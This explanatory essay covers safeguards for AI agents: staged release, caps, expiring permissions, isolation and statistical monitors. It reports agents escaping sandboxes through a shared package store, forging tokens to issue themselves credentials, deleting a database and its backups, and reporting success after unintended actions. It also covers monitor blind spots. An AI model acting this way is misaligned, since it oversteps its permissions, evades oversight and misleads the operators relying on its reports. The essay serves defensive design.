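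A good recovery system could have the same effect inside a company, because engineers who trust the stop may test less. Suppose faulty updates rise from one every two years to one a month after the payment company installs its 5-second stop. They would then cost $60,000 a year, compared with the original $1.8 million. Faulty updates would have to become 720 times as common as before the stop, nearly one a day, to cancel its benefit.

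The objection is stronger if the extra failures include some that the stop cannot catch. If one faulty update in fifty also caused an irreversible $2 million payment, the expected loss from those payments would rise from $20,000 to $480,000 a year. The company could reduce the temptation to be careless by charging each failure to the budget of the team that released the update.

### Fast repair or rare failure

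In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Berkeley and Stanford made a general case for fast repair under the name recovery-oriented computing. In *Recovery Oriented Computing* (2002), Patterson, Brown and colleagues argued that engineers will never eliminate hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors, so they have to cope with them.

Their argument rests on a ratio. When repairs are short compared with the time between failures, the share of time that a service is down is roughly:

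unavailability = average repair time ÷ average time between failures

Repairing a service ten times faster reduces downtime by as much as making it fail a tenth as often. A server that fails every 1,000 hours and takes an hour to repair is down about 0.1% of the time. Cutting the repair time to six minutes reduces this to 0.01%, and so does increasing the time between failures to 10,000 hours.

Faster repair is easier to verify than less frequent failure. An engineer can break a test server and time the repair in an afternoon. Confirming that a server fails only once every 10,000 hours requires watching one server for well over a year, or many servers for less time.

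Downtime is a poor measure of some AI failures. An agent that sends money to the wrong account is still running, so it counts as available. The case for recovery-oriented computing is strongest where the loss comes mainly from the interruption, as with an internal search tool that staff can do without for ten minutes.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide spending in a similar way for risks that could kill everyone. A threat has to get through three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience leaves some people alive and able to rebuild. The probability of extinction from one threat is:

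p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, g the probability that a catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If these are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the probability of extinction, p, is 1%. Halving any of the three lowers p to 0.5%. Subtracting 0.1 from c also lowers p to 0.5%, but subtracting 0.1 from g lowers it only to 0.8%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability the available money could halve the most times.

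A probability near 100% is probably harder to halve than a smaller one. If a large asteroid causes a catastrophe on Earth, it will almost certainly be a global one, and little can be done at that stage. Money would probably do more good if spent on finding and deflecting asteroids beforehand, and on securing food production afterwards, than on the response.

Counting halvings works because the three probabilities multiply. The loss from the bad update is also a product of three factors, which are frequency, harm rate and shortfall. Cutting the shortfall from 3,600 seconds to 5 halves the loss more than nine times, and better testing could hardly reduce it as much. Counting halvings does not work for the mistaken payment, because halving the shortfall there does not reduce the loss.

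Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should be spread across all three layers, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. A small budget may be spent before that happens, so concentrating it on one layer can be better. They don't cover how to divide money between different threats. They also leave out interactions between layers, though they mention that traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

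### The dispute over AI

Gruetzemacher argues that resilience to the risks of advanced AI is "highly tractable" compared with slowing AI development, which is politically contentious, or solving alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), which nobody yet knows how to do.

One kind of resilience measure keeps an AI system containable even after people have lost control of it. For example, robots could be designed to stop working unless infrastructure under human control regularly renewed a cryptographic authorisation. The other kind limits the damage that containment itself causes. If a country has secured its supplies of food and medicine, its leaders may be more willing to order a drastic shutdown.

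The opposing view is that spending on recovery is worthless where the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three such losses: human extinction, a collapse from which no viable civilisation can return, and a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's future. Gruetzemacher accepts this view for cases in which regaining control is impossible.

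The remaining disagreement is about what money spent before a disaster can do. Sienicki and Sienicki treat a catastrophe as recoverable while people survive with enough capacity to rebuild and regain control of their future. Stored food could help keep a disaster from becoming permanent, although it would be useless after extinction. In the expected-cost formula, this benefit reduces the frequency of permanent loss, so it counts as prevention even though the money buys supplies for recovery. The robot authorisation also works in advance, by limiting what a runaway system can do. The objection therefore doesn't apply to much of what Gruetzemacher calls resilience.

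Gruetzemacher argues that the work is tractable because it could begin soon and would meet less political resistance, but the paper does not estimate how much risk a given sum would remove, so it is unclear whether the work is good value. Gruetzemacher also concedes that experts would have to draw up an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep an AI system containable, that this would take significant resources, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage it. Many of the measures may have little effect unless countries adopt them widely, which brings back some of the political difficulty.

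Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, takes a middle position. Mengesha argues that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk, but that additional effort may achieve more elsewhere because even 99% reliable prevention is unlikely to contain every failure. Mengesha describes rollback and incident response as underdeveloped compared with testing and usage rules.

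Diminishing returns make Mengesha's argument plausible, but neglect alone does not show that more spending would be worthwhile. Responses to asteroid impacts are also underdeveloped, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would leave them that way. The argument is more persuasive for AI failures that people can still interrupt or repair.

Mengesha also explains why companies might spend too little on resilience even where it pays. A company gains customers by moving quickly, while much of the benefit of withstanding a shock goes to other people. In the payment company's case, if each misdirected payment costs a supplier $50 in late fees and borrowing, an hour-long failure costs suppliers another $360,000. The company will leave that amount out of its calculation unless it has to compensate them.

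### Estimating the frequency of rare failures

All these calculations need a value for f, which is hardest to estimate for the failures that do the most damage. Linkov, Trump and Fox-Lent (2016), in *Resilience*, warn that conventional risk assessments may dismiss some events as too unlikely to deserve money. They favour planning for a "soft landing", in which a system limits the harm from a shock and recovers quickly, over relying on hardening its weak parts. They also acknowledge that resilience is harder to quantify than conventional risk, because it deals with uncertain threats, and that poor data will produce poor results in either analysis.

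A short record gives only a rough estimate of how often an error like the mistaken payment will occur. Suppose the company has had one in ten years, and such errors occur independently at a constant rate. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 400 years to more than one every two years, so the expected loss could be between $5,000 and $1.1 million a year. A company that had used its agents for one year without such an error could rule out, with the same confidence, only a rate above three a year. Replacing the model adds to the uncertainty, because the old model's record may be a poor guide to how often the new one will make the error.

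The company can still make some decisions by working out how often the failure would have to happen for a measure to pay for itself. The $50,000 cap costs $12,000 a year in approvals and saves $1.95 million each time it limits a mistake. It pays for itself if the mistake would happen more than once in about 160 years, which is true across most of the interval. A testing programme that cost $150,000 a year and halved the frequency would pay for itself only if the mistake would otherwise happen more than once in about seven years. The company cannot tell from the ten-year record whether it would, so it has a much stronger case for the cap than for the testing.

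## Limiting harm before release when no warning is expected

If an alarm would come too late, an operator has to limit the possible harm before the system goes live. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued for such safeguards in a statement the agency published in 2026, after AI models under evaluation had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet. He warned that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough". Six kinds of limit work without an alarm.

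| Limit | What triggers it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The operator changes the system | A new fault reaching every agent at once |
| Narrow permissions | An agent attempts an action it has no permission for | Actions outside the agent's job |
| Caps | A payment, a total or a running time reaches a set figure | Losses above that figure |
| Waiting period or second approval | An agent requests an irreversible action | Irreversible acts that nobody has checked |
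| Expiring permission | Time runs out without a renewal | An agent carrying on after people lose track of it |
| Isolation | An agent tries to reach something outside its boundary | Harm spreading to other systems |

### Staged release

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users or tasks and widens the share only if nothing goes wrong. If the invented payment company had put its faulty update on only 2 of its 200 agents, or 1%, those two together would make 6 payments a minute and misdirect a fifth of them. The company would lose $10 a second instead of $1,000, and an hour's delay in stopping the agents would cost $36,000 instead of $3.6 million.

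The drawback is that a small share also takes longer to reveal a fault. If a fault strikes each payment independently with probability p, the chance of it appearing at least once in n payments is:

chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a rare fault, this chance reaches 95% when n is about 3 ÷ p, so a fault that occurs once in 100,000 payments takes about 300,000 payments to find. The account-number fault is common, affecting one payment in five, so 14 payments are enough, and two agents make that many in 140 seconds.

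| Share of agents on the new version | Payments a day | Time to a 95% chance of seeing the rare fault |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 8,640 | 35 days |
| 10% | 86,400 | 3.5 days |
| 100% | 864,000 | 8 hours |

These times hold only if the agents work around the clock and someone recognises the fault when it happens. If staff overlook half of the errors, the 1% stage has to last about 69 days.

Few companies would wait that long. A day at 1% followed by a day at 10% covers about 95,000 payments, which gives a 61% chance of seeing the rare fault. Waiting also delays the update's benefits. If the new version would save $2,000 a day across all the agents, keeping it at 1% for 35 days forgoes about $69,000 in savings. If the update closes a security hole, 99% of the agents stay vulnerable in the meantime.

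Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much each error costs. If the rare fault misdirects an ordinary $500 payment, the full service would lose about $4,300 a day, and the company might reasonably release the update sooner and repair errors as it finds them. If the fault sends out $2 million at a time, the company still loses $2 million before it discovers the fault, but a staged release reduces the number of further losses before it can react. With three days between the first loss and its discovery, the full service would make about 26 more of these payments on average, while two agents would probably make none. Because staging limits only the number of such losses, the company also needs a cap on the size of each one.

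### Faults that strike everywhere at once

The arithmetic assumes that each payment is a separate test with the same chance of exposing the fault. That assumption fails for faults that depend on a date, a particular input or a change in the outside world. Suppose the new version misreads dates in January and the company starts its 35-day trial in October. The two agents make 300,000 payments without an error, the company moves the other 198 to the new version, and on 1 January all 200 agents fail at once. More payments in October would not have revealed the fault. If a bank changes its account-number format, the old version may fail too, and a staged release cannot limit the harm because the failure did not come from a release.

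Other faults appear only when many agents run together. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion describes agents that left notes in a shared store of software packages. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. If only two agents had been running a trial version, they might never have found each other's notes.

Engineers can look for date faults by setting a test system's clock forward and replaying old invoices. They can also keep some agents on an older version so that a single fault is less likely to stop them all. This requires maintaining two versions and helps only if the older one lacks the fault.

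The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows the risk of releasing software in stages but not the data it reads. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent small files describing new attack patterns. Customers could hold back new versions of the software, but the files went to everyone at once. According to the company's review, it released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

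In its later root-cause analysis, CrowdStrike found that the new file made the software check a 21st input when the surrounding code supplied only 20, so the software read past the end of the list and crashed. This mismatch had been present for months, but no earlier file had required the 21st input. A staged release of the software could have run for all those months without revealing the flaw.

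Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it. Machines that had already loaded it crashed, and many crashed again on every restart, before they could download a correction. Technicians often had to start these machines in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, which also required a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. The file was distributed for little more than an hour, and about 99% of the affected software was running again by 29 July, ten days later.

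CrowdStrike has since adopted staged release for these files. Each file goes to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, and the company withdraws it if problems appear. Customers also have more control over when they receive the files. Because the files counter new attacks, customers who receive them later wait longer for protection. For an operator of AI agents, the equivalent files are system prompts, stored memory and reference data such as the supplier register. Changes to these need staging as much as software changes do.

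### Narrow permissions

Operators can remove some risks by not using an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. If an agent is still the best choice, operators next need to decide what it may do.

The NCSC published interim advice on agentic AI security on 20 August 2026 and plans to replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. In *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, Turner reports that the NCSC advises organisations to first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, then write down what it may and may not do, including red lines it must not cross. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from any human user's, and only the permissions its task requires. The NCSC counts every key,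 token and logged-in session an agent can reach as part of its "blast radius", the range of things it could damage. Organisations can choose whether to follow these recommendations.

A narrow permission can prevent harm from a fault that nobody has noticed. Suppose the payment tool can pay only accounts in the supplier register. The update that misreads account numbers would then cause almost no loss, because the tool would reject each wrong number unless it happened to belong to another supplier. However, new suppliers would have to wait for staff to register them. If 30 suppliers a day open or change accounts and each check takes ten minutes, the checks take five staff hours a day. The limit fails if a fraudster persuades staff to change a genuine supplier's account number, because the register is then wrong.

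Limits on an agent's permissions also fail when the agent finds credentials that weren't issued to it. GitGuardian's *AI Agents Security for Developers* describes an agent that deleted a company's live database in nine seconds using an access token unrelated to its task. Digitalisation World's *Stopping AI agents from running riot* covers what appears to be the same case, the PocketOS incident, and reports that the agent had been trying to fix a bug. It also wiped the backups, which is a reason to keep backups out of an agent's reach. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Operators therefore have to control which credentials an agent can find as well as which ones they issue. One method the NCSC suggests is a proxy, a program that adds the credential to the agent's requests as it forwards them, so the agent never holds it.

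Written instructions are the easiest limit to add but the least certain to work. After the intrusion, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during a cybersecurity test. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get. But if agents originally did this in one run in ten, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about ten cases in 10,000 runs. The NCSC advises against relying on prompts alone. It also warns that an agent may lose an instruction during a long task, when its software compresses earlier text to save space, so operators may need to repeat important instructions.

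### Caps on value, rate and running time

A cap on single payments costs little compared with the losses it prevents, but it doesn't limit the total. With a $50,000 cap and three payments a minute per agent, the 200 agents could together send $10 million within 20 seconds. The company also needs a cap on the agents' combined payments.

A cap on total payments would have to be high. The agents normally send $300,000 a minute, so even a cap at that level would allow $18 million to be misdirected in an hour. A cap on an unusual kind of payment can be much lower. Suppose the company normally sends a total of $60,000 a day to accounts it has never paid before, and caps that total at $100,000. The account-number fault sends $1,000 a second to unfamiliar accounts, so it would reach the cap within 100 seconds. The loss could not exceed $100,000 that day even if no monitor raised an alarm. However,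 the cap would also delay genuine payments on a day when several large suppliers joined.

Caps do not catch errors that look like normal business. An update that overpaid familiar suppliers by 5% would stay below every limit described here. Caps also fail if each agent keeps its own count, because no agent would see the combined total. The payment tool or the bank should keep the combined count, and the agents should not be able to change it.

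OpenAI's report gives a reason to cap running time as well. The longer its agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board. Hard tasks had a similar effect. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more computation than its products do, to measure the most they could achieve. A tighter limit would have cut off many of the fruitless attempts, but also some slow ones that would have succeeded. In an ordinary business, it is usually better for an agent to pass an unreadable invoice to a person than to keep looking for a way to pay it.

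### Waiting periods and second approvals

A waiting period creates warning time by delaying harm, but it must last longer than detection and cancellation combined. In the invented case of the forged $2 million invoice, the company's reconciliation check finds the payment three days after the bank has sent it. If the company held large payments for one day, the money would still leave two days before the check, so the hold would delay honest payments without stopping the forged one. A four-day hold would give staff one day to cancel the payment, provided that the check covered pending payments as well as completed ones.

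The delay need not inconvenience suppliers. If an invoice is due in 30 days, the company can start the four-day hold when the invoice arrives. Urgent payments are harder to handle because a fraudster can also claim that a payment is urgent.

A second approval can be quicker, but its value depends on how carefully the reviewer checks each payment. If 400 payments a year exceed the cap and there is one forgery in ten years, the reviewer sees 3,999 genuine payments and one forged one. After a few hundred, the reviewer may start approving payments out of habit. Lowering the cap makes this worse because it adds more genuine payments to the queue.

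The reviewer also needs evidence that did not come from the agent. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber says that an agent sometimes takes an unintended action and then reports that the task went fine. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary could think carefully and still approve a forged invoice. Calling the supplier on a number already on file takes longer but provides an independent check.

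Software can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI offers customers a mode in which a second model examines any action that needs extra permission and can block it or ask the user. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the intrusion, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and the agents in those records were not trying to get past such a reviewer. Catching most dangerous actions may be enough to interrupt continuing harm, but if the harm is a single $2 million payment, the money is lost if the reviewer misses it.

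### Permission that expires

An operator can issue permissions that expire after a fixed time unless renewed. An agent then stops by default if staff forget about it, lose contact with it or fail to act. Expiry also limits how long a stolen credential works. In earlier guidance, the NCSC recommended giving agents the least access they need for the shortest time required, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

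A shorter permission limits the loss more but has to be renewed more often. In the table's hypothetical example, all 200 agents renew together, a renewal requires a sample of recent payments to match the supplier register, and one renewal in 10,000 fails for technical reasons.

| Permission lasts | Largest loss from the account-number fault | Renewals a day | Needless interruptions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
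| 1 minute | $60,000 | 288,000 | 29 a day |
| 15 minutes | $900,000 | 19,200 | 2 a day |
| 8 hours | $28.8 million | 600 | 1 every 17 days |

An interruption here pauses one agent, which matters little when 199 others can take over its work. An agent whose pause could hurt people would need a safe state to enter when its permission lapsed. GitGuardian's *Short-Lived Credentials in Agentic Systems* lists practical problems, including failed renewals, clocks that disagree and an unavailable credential store. It recommends basing a credential's duration on the kind of agent and what the credential allows it to do.

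Expiring permissions offer little protection against a faulty agent if a program automatically renews them on request, because it will also renew the permissions of an agent that is misdirecting money. Most of the protection comes from the check before renewal.

Agents can also attack the renewal system, and a short credential lifetime does not stop an agent that can make its own replacements. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents sent a forged administrator token to the package store's renewal service, which should have rejected it but returned a valid one. The following month, agents running a different model found a key that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials.

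### Layers of isolation

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, whatever permissions it has inside the boundary. Developers usually isolate an agent in a sandbox with its own restrictions on files, computing hardware and network connections. NVIDIA advises software developers to block connections from a sandbox unless a person approves them, partly because developers' machines often hold keys to other systems.

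The NCSC likewise recommends refusing network connections by default and allowing only those on a list. Its interim advice ranks network limits on four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside network, with the model running locally. A similar scale for computing hardware runs from sharing a machine with other work to having a dedicated one. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* and Turner both report that the NCSC advises organisations to always run agents in a robust sandbox, whereas Infosecurity Magazine describes this as a recommendation for higher-risk uses.

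Strict isolation removes much of an agent's usefulness. The payment agents could not work at the NCSC's strictest network level because they have to reach a bank. They could work with connections to only the bank, the supplier register and the model, but then they could not look up an unfamiliar supplier online.

A single boundary may have an unknown flaw, so operators use several. If two independent boundaries each fail in one attack in 100, both fail in one attack in 10,000. But if both rely on a service that an attacker can take over in one attack in 200, their combined failure rate can be no lower than one in 200.

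OpenAI's package store was a shared service of this kind. The agents in its cybersecurity tests had no direct internet access, but they could reach the store, which could reach the internet. After agents took control of the store in June, OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the known weak points, but agents found another way through within days.

OpenAI's August report lists its new isolation and network measures under "changes made", but the wording shows that several were unfinished.

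| OpenAI measure | Status in the August 2026 report |
|---|---|
| A virtual machine (a simulated computer) around every workload in the affected research environment | Required since 20 July |
| Removal of the package store from that environment | Done |
| No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk workloads, apart from a service holding saved copies of web pages for tasks that need it | Described as in force |
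| Separate network limits at the sandbox and at the wider computer cluster | Described as in force |
| Outbound connections from all research clusters limited to approved destinations | Under way |
| Isolation or replacement of other shared services | Under way |
| Regular attacks on the boundaries by OpenAI's own models | In development, with first assessments by existing security teams |

These entries are the company's own account. The plan to set separate limits at the sandbox and the cluster addresses the weakness that the package store exposed, because a compromised service would still face a second barrier. How well the barriers hold will depend partly on unfinished work on the remaining shared services.

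### How limits loosen

Each of these limits sometimes blocks useful work, and critics can fairly object that people will loosen them until they no longer protect much. OpenAI's experience supports the objection. Before the intrusion, OpenAI had weighed security against usefulness and let some workloads reach the web or the package store because their tasks required it. Some workloads had stricter rules than others. The new rules still allow research workloads outside the high-risk group to fetch live web pages, case by case. OpenAI also observes that security gaps often come from human error or from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks.

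The same pattern has appeared in older industries. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle exploded after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew of the risk. Vaughan used "normalization of deviance" to describe how an organisation comes to treat departures from safe practice as ordinary. The paper adds that organisations undervalue the discipline of following procedures that seem unnecessary, and that incentives favour new functions over safety work, which appears to add cost and delay.

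Their account of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how an exception can seem reasonable when someone asks for it. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the airliner. The airliner's version differed in important ways that the company had not told pilots about. A manager who extends an agent's permissions because they caused no trouble in another department makes a similar argument. Researchers studied these cases because they ended in disaster, so the cases show how limits can erode but not how often a loosened limit leads to harm.

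Exceptions that each look harmless can add up to a serious risk if nobody removes them. Suppose the payment company grants two a month, each with an independent 1% chance per year of opening a route to serious harm. If all 24 remain after a year, the chance that at least one opens such a route in the following year is 21%. If each exception lapses after three months, only about six are open at any time, and the chance falls to 6%.

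Operators can therefore make the exceptions expire too. Anyone who wants to keep an exception then has to justify it again, perhaps to someone who did not approve it the first time. GitGuardian recommends something close to this for long-lived credentials, which it would allow only as monitored exceptions with a clear owner.

Loosening a limit is sometimes right. The NCSC suggests running agents only in office hours at first, when people are available to watch them, and extending their work to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The payment company could apply the same test to its caps. If an approval threshold is so low that it costs more in staff time than it saves, managers should raise it before staff start looking for ways around it. But a long quiet period is a poor reason to raise the cap on payments to unfamiliar accounts, which may go unused for years and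 still be the only limit that stops a faulty update overnight.

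## Detecting harm and stopping automatically within seconds

Limits set before release reduce the harm a fault can do. An automatic stop ends the fault while it is still running, if software recognises it in time. Tools for this are already on sale, including one from CrowdStrike that terminates an AI agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga points out that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it".

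### From a measurement to a stop

The invented payment company could compare the account number on each payment with the supplier register and flag any mismatch. When the account-number fault occurs, a monitor that reads prepared payments has ten seconds to raise an alarm before any harm occurs, while one that reads the bank's confirmations can raise an alarm only after the harm has occurred.

Checking every payment as the agents prepare it adds almost no delay to detection, while checking once a minute adds 30 seconds on average. If a fault misdirects $1,000 a second, that delay costs $30,000. The company also needs a rule for missing readings, because a monitor that has lost its connection sends no alerts, just as it would if the service were healthy. The company can have the monitor send a regular signal and pause payments if the signal stops.

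A single flag is weak evidence of harm, since genuine suppliers sometimes change banks. Suppose the check flags 1% of payments in normal operation. At 10 payments a second, that averages one flag every ten seconds, so a company that halted everything at the first flag would make very few payments. It could instead hold each flagged payment, which causes little disruption, and stop all 200 agents only when flags become much more frequent than usual.

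### Holding an action or reviewing it afterwards

A blocking check holds an action until it passes, while an after-the-fact check lets the action go ahead and examines the record later. The AI developer Anthropic divides its safeguards the same way, into "blocking interventions" and "asynchronous monitoring".

When a single action does all the harm, such as a $2 million payment to a forger, only a check that must pass before the action goes ahead can prevent it. If the harm continues over time, a quick review after the action can still prevent most of the loss.

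Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that can block actions by Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent can read files and edit the user's current project without this check, because those actions change nothing or are easy to review and undo. A second model must approve riskier actions, such as running system commands or fetching web pages, before the agent can take them. This model first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reasons about the action more carefully and may then allow it. A blocked agent can try a safer approach, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and hands over to a person.

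In one case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of processors. The check flagged the commands before they ran, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A review a minute later might have been too late to save the jobs.

Blocking every doubtful action can take a lot of staff time. If the payment company held every flagged payment, it would hold 8,640 harmless ones a day, and staff would spend 144 hours a day releasing them at one minute each. If it applied the same check only to the 400 payments a year above its $50,000 cap, it would hold about four harmless payments a year. The company can therefore hold flagged large payments until a person reviews them, but it needs a method that takes less staff time for the rest.

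A check on single actions can also miss harm that builds up over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step may look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome. After a long-running agent behaved in unwanted ways, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it for the user to examine. The company replayed a small set of earlier failures with its new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the remaining misses low in severity. The replay is only a rough test because the agent did not always repeat its earlier behaviour.

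After-the-fact checks are weaker still if they cover only a sample. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from its model evaluations afterward, although it monitored some high-risk ones in real time. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) puts the sampling rate at 0.2% in the area where the company's cyber incidents occurred. At that rate, a single harmful transcript has a one-in-500 chance of being sampled, and there would have to be about 1,500 harmful transcripts for a 95% chance of sampling at least one.

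The same article describes agents at Anthropic that ran outside the monitoring altogether. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were missing. For its evaluations, Anthropic has since built a real-time check that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape the test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

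### Adding up weak evidence

To decide when flags have become too frequent, the payment company could use the CUSUM test, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The test keeps a running score. Each observation raises or lowers the score according to how much likelier that observation is under the fault than in normal operation:

log-likelihood ratio = ln(probability under the fault ÷ probability in normal operation)

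new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + log-likelihood ratio)

The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, h. Suppose that the register check flags 20% of payments under the account-number fault, compared with the usual 1%. A flag adds ln(0.20 ÷ 0.01), or 3.00, to the score. A payment without a flag adds ln(0.80 ÷ 0.99), which is −0.21. In normal operation the rare flags do not make up for the many small deductions, so the score keeps falling back to zero. Under the fault it rises by an average of 0.43 per payment:

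information per payment = 0.20 × 3.00 − 0.80 × 0.21 = 0.43

Resetting the score at zero keeps a long quiet period from hiding a new fault. Without the reset, one normal day would take the score down to about −156,000, and a new fault would have to run for ten hours to bring it back to zero.

The threshold h sets how often false alarms occur. In normal operation the likelihood ratio averages 1, so the evidence accumulated from any given payment onward has at most a 1 in e^h chance of ever reaching h. The mean time between false alarms is therefore at least e^h observations. The average delay in detecting a real fault is about h divided by the information per observation.

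The company makes about 315 million payments a year if its agents work around the clock. To have no more than one false alarm a year on average, it needs e^h to equal 315 million, which makes h about 19.6. The delay is then 19.6 ÷ 0.43, or about 46 payments, which take roughly 5 seconds. The table shows other choices and how much money would be misdirected under each if the monitor reads payments as they leave.

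| Average time between false alarms, at least | Threshold h | Payments before the alarm | Seconds | Money misdirected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 10.5 | 24 | 2.4 | $2,400 |
| 1 day | 13.7 | 32 | 3.2 | $3,200 |
| 1 year | 19.6 | 46 | 4.6 | $4,600 |
| 100 years | 24.2 | 56 | 5.6 | $5,600 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays the alarm by only about five payments, or half a second. The company would gain little by accepting a false alarm every day to save 1.4 seconds.

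If the monitor reads prepared payments instead, the alarm comes on average about five seconds before the first payment leaves, which is enough time for the three-second stop in the earlier example. But the delay before the alarm varies randomly, and roughly one time in ten it exceeds seven seconds, so the stop comes too late to prevent all of the harm.

George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no test with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter average delay in the worst case. His proof assumes that observations are independent and that the engineer knows both flag rates, but neither assumption is certain to hold in practice. For example, if a supplier with seven invoices in the queue changes banks, seven flags in a row raise the score to 21 and stop the whole service. The company could avoid this by counting only one flag per supplier.

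A test tuned to the wrong flag rate can miss a fault entirely. If a milder fault raised the flag rate to only 5% of payments, the score would still tend to fall, because rates below about 6.6% count as closer to normal. A second test, tuned to 5%, would detect the fault after about 475 payments, or 47 seconds. Running both tests catches both faults but allows up to two false alarms a year.

Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks is a simpler way to add up evidence. Anthropic measured false blocks on 0.4% of ordinary actions, so a harmless agent would reach the limit after about 5,000 actions. A CUSUM score would fall between those scattered blocks, so it suits long-running agents better.

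### Smaller releases and the loss before the alarm

The CUSUM test needs a certain number of payments to detect a fault, whichever agents make them. If only 2 of the 200 agents run the faulty update, they take nearly eight minutes to make 46 payments. A fifth of those payments go astray, just as they would with all 200 agents, so the average loss before the alarm is still $4,600. The staged release reduces only the company's losses after the alarm.

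| Invented account-number fault | All 200 agents | 2 agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time to alarm | 4.6 seconds | 7.6 minutes |
| Loss before the alarm | $4,600 | $4,600 |
| Further loss if stopping takes 3 seconds | $3,000 | $30 |
| Further loss if stopping takes an hour | $3.6 million | $36,000 |

Staging is therefore worthwhile mainly when the response has a fixed delay, such as the time staff need to reach a decision. With an automatic stop that takes 3 seconds, staging saves only about $3,000 per failure.

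The monitor must also score the trial agents separately. If it pools all 200 agents, the fault raises the overall flag rate from 1% to about 1.2%, a change much too small for this test to detect.

### Two votes out of three

Industrial safety systems often use three sensors and stop the process when any two agree. A single broken sensor therefore cannot cause or prevent a stop, and engineers can test one sensor without shutting the plant down.

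Suppose that three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, a two-out-of-three vote misses an action only when at least two monitors miss it:

chance of a miss = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The same calculation for false alarms gives 0.03%. Other voting rules improve one rate at the expense of the other.

| Votes needed for an alarm | Harmful actions missed | False alarms |
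|---|---:|---:|
| One monitor alone | 10% | 1% |
| Any 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All 3 | 27% | 0.0001% |

Even at 0.03%, the payment service would have about 257 false alarms a day. The company could use the vote to decide which payments to hold, but it would still need a test such as CUSUM to decide when to stop the whole service.

Monitors built on similar models are unlikely to make independent errors, because they may have learned from much the same data and often receive the same incomplete record of what the agent did. Suppose the three monitors all miss the same 5% of harmful actions, and the rest of their errors are independent. The vote then misses 5.8% of harmful actions, about twice as many as if all their errors were independent. False alarms increase by a larger factor. If half of each monitor's false alarms come from harmless actions that mislead all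 three, the vote's false alarm rate rises from 0.03% to 0.5%.

Anthropic figures reported by Axios suggest that such blind spots are real. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and caught eight every time, so its average chance of catching an attack in one run was between 23% and 47%. If every attack had even a 23% chance of being caught in each run, ten runs would completely miss only about three of the 40. Running the same monitor repeatedly therefore adds little protection against the attacks it tends to miss.

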